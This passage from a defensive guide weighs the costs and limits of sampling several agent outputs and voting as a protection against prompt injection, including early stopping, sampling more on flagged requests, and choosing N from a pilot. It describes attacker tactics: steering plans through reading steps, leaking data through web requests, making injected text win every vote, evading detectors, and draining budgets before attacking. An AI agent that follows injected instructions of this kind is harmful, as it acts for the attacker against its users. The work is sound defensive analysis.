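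The prompt also grows, because each call includes the earlier steps. If it starts at 4,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the 100 calls contain 1.35 million input tokens in total, of which only 23,000 are new. With 200-token actions and the prices above, the task costs $7.25 without caching and about $1.28 if cached input is billed at a tenth of the input price.

The selector has to choose before any action takes effect, as with tool calls during reasoning. Sampling five complete runs and choosing the best also takes 100 calls, and it is safe only if each run uses its own copy of the environment.

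A developer could save money by drawing several samples only for steps that have effects outside the agent. If four of the 20 steps write, send or pay for something, and each of those gets five samples, the agent makes 36 calls instead of 100. But the reading steps then get only one sample each, and an attacker can use them to steer the plan before it reaches a protected step. Some steps that appear only to read also have effects, since a request for a web page can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

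### Stopping once a vote is settled

In a vote of five, three matching answers settle the result, so the system can skip any remaining samples. With more than two possible answers, it can stop once the leading answer is ahead of the second by more votes than remain. The result is the same as in the full vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* cites an adaptive version of self-consistency that Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues published in 2023.

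If there are two possible answers and each sample is wrong 20% of the time, a vote of five that stops once one answer has three votes needs 3.6 samples on average, but the system has to draw them one at a time. A compromise is to draw three in parallel and two more only if the first three disagree. That takes 4.0 samples on average and at most two rounds.

The system saves the most samples on inputs where the samples agree, and a strong attack can make them agree. If an injected instruction changes 99% of samples, the vote nearly always ends after three samples and returns the attacker's answer. Stopping early doesn't cause this failure, since the full vote would have failed too. But a system that treats an early stop as a sign of safety would give these requests the least scrutiny.

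An attacker can also split the votes, which forces the system to draw every sample it allows. If the limit is five samples, this costs the defender little. A rule that keeps sampling until the answers agree has no built-in limit, so developers should always set one. They should also cap the length of each answer, because if an attacker's text makes the model write at length, the defender pays for the extra length in all N samples.

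### Spending more on some requests

Many services could use one sample for most requests and several for those that look suspicious. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks, and a detector flags 90% of the attacks and 3% of the other requests. If only flagged requests get five samples, the service makes about 11,500 calls, compared with 50,000 if every request gets five. Suppose also that attacks succeed 40% of the time against one sample and 10% of the time against five. The attack success rate (ASR) is then 13%, slightly worse than the 10% from using five samples for every request.

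An attacker who learns to make attacks look harmless removes most of the benefit. If the detector flags only 20% of these attacks, the attack success rate rises to 34%. Someone who wants to run up the bill can send harmless requests that look suspicious, each of which costs five times as much to answer. A spending limit for each account helps, but if the service goes back to one sample at the limit, an attacker can use up the budget first and attack afterwards. It is safer to delay requests over the limit or send them to a person.

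A system could also draw more samples when the first few disagree. *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (2026) takes five outputs from a very small model and uses the winning answer's share of the votes as a confidence score. But drawing more samples only when that score is low would miss the insecure programs that Rahman and colleagues studied, because the models repeatedly wrote the same flaws.

A trigger based on what a request would do is harder to fool. The guard for governance proposals requires an explicit address, amount or named operation for proposals that transfer money or change control, and accepts vaguer wording for minor actions. It identifies the actions by simulating the code, so a reassuring description doesn't move a proposal into the low-risk group. This also works for an agent whose software can detect that the next action is a payment. An attacker might split a large payment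 into many small ones, so the threshold should apply to the running total.

### Choosing N from a pilot

The pilot needs clean inputs, attacked inputs and a few requests that merely look harmful, all from the task the system will do. For each input, the developer should draw one large pool of samples and use it to estimate the results for every smaller N. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) does this with 128 answers per problem. For each N, it draws 500 random subsets of that size, takes a vote in each and averages the results.

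The same pool shows whether the samples or the selector are the problem. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) reports curves for both the chance that at least one of k samples is right and the chance that a vote among them is right. Suppose four answers in a pool of ten are right and the other six share one wrong answer. Five answers drawn at random include a right one 98% of the time, but their vote is right only 26% of the time. In this case, a better selector would help far more than extra samples.

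The developer should then plot ASR, utility on clean inputs, utility under attack and cost against N, starting at N = 1. Without the N = 1 result, the developer may not notice that extra samples made results worse. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), where models checked steps in mathematical solutions, voting cut one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores from 76% to 32%. When *The Consensus Trap* (2026) tested votes in which most of the agents were corrupted, accuracy fell from 46% with one vote to 27% with 40.

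Putting a price on errors lets us use the curves to choose the number of samples. In the invented example below, one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a wrong answer to an ordinary request costs 10 cents. The samples share a free cache, and the prices are the ones used earlier. The last two columns add the cost of the samples to the expected cost of errors.

| N | ASR | Utility | Samples | Total if a successful attack costs $100 | Total if it costs $1,000 |
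|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 85% | 2.5 cents | 8.0 cents | 44.0 cents |
| 3 | 28% | 88% | 3.5 cents | **7.5 cents** | 32.7 cents |
| 5 | 25% | 89% | 4.5 cents | 8.1 cents | **30.6 cents** |
| 9 | 24% | 89% | 6.5 cents | 10.0 cents | 31.6 cents |

The best N is three if a successful attack costs $100 and five if it costs $1,000. Without a cache, the samples cost 2.5 cents each, and N = 1 is cheapest in the $100 case. The calculation also depends on the share of requests that are attacks. Nobody knows this share in advance, and it will rise if attacks are profitable, so developers should repeat the calculation with several values for it. If even the lowest ASR on the curve is unacceptable, no choice of N will be enough, and the system needs a different defence or fewer permissions.

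Small differences between neighbouring values of N are often noise, like the difference of one false alarm between three votes and five in the governance test. If the pilot shows no clear difference between two values, the smaller one is the sensible choice.

Resampling from a pool assumes that the attack stays the same as N changes, but a real attacker can adapt to the system. The developer should therefore build new attacks against the chosen N and selector, test them on inputs that were not used to make that choice, and allow as many retries as a real attacker would have. A new model, prompt or price list is a reason to run the pilot again.
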